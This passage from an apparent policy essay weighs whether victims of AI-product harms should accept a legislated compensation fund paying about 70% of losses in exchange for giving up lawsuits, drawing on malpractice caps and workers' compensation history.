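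The last row, in today's dollars, shows a coalition breaking up after the law passes. Someone who loses $60,000 now gets $21,000, when a lawsuit would have left her with $40,000. She has good reason to join the lawyers in asking for repeal, and companies have more reason than before to block an increase in compensation.

The example assumes that courts let victims sue over purely financial losses. If courts don't, companies owe little today and have nothing to gain from a fund, so victims may need to win in court before anyone will bargain with them.

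### Does designing for passage concede too much?

A critic could object that this design gives the industry a veto over its own liability. The companies that cause the harm pay less, and victims get 70% of their money because full payment would upset the coalition. History partly supports this objection. Californians injured by malpractice lived with a fixed cap for 47 years, and Pierson's work suggests that a generous concession to an industry will create defenders of that concession.

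But the value of the concession depends on what victims would get otherwise. The 4,000 people with small losses in the example get nothing from their full right to sue, so 70% is a large improvement. A parent whose child died after using a chatbot may have a valuable claim under existing law, with access to the company's internal documents, so she should demand much more before giving it up. A single bargain for both would be unfair to one of them, which is another reason to limit a fund to one class of harm.

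Concessions also differ in how easily a later legislature can undo them. Minnesota's unions accepted low workers' compensation benefits and later got them raised. Victims can compromise on the starting level of benefits if the law indexes them, publishes the claims data and preserves some access to the courts. They should be much less willing to accept secret records, immunity for auditors or a ban on state claims, because each would make it harder to discover that the bargain was bad or to replace it.

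Sometimes the critic will be right and victims should refuse to compromise, since they keep their existing claims if a bill fails. The case for compromise is strongest for victims whose claims are worth little, such as the supply firm.
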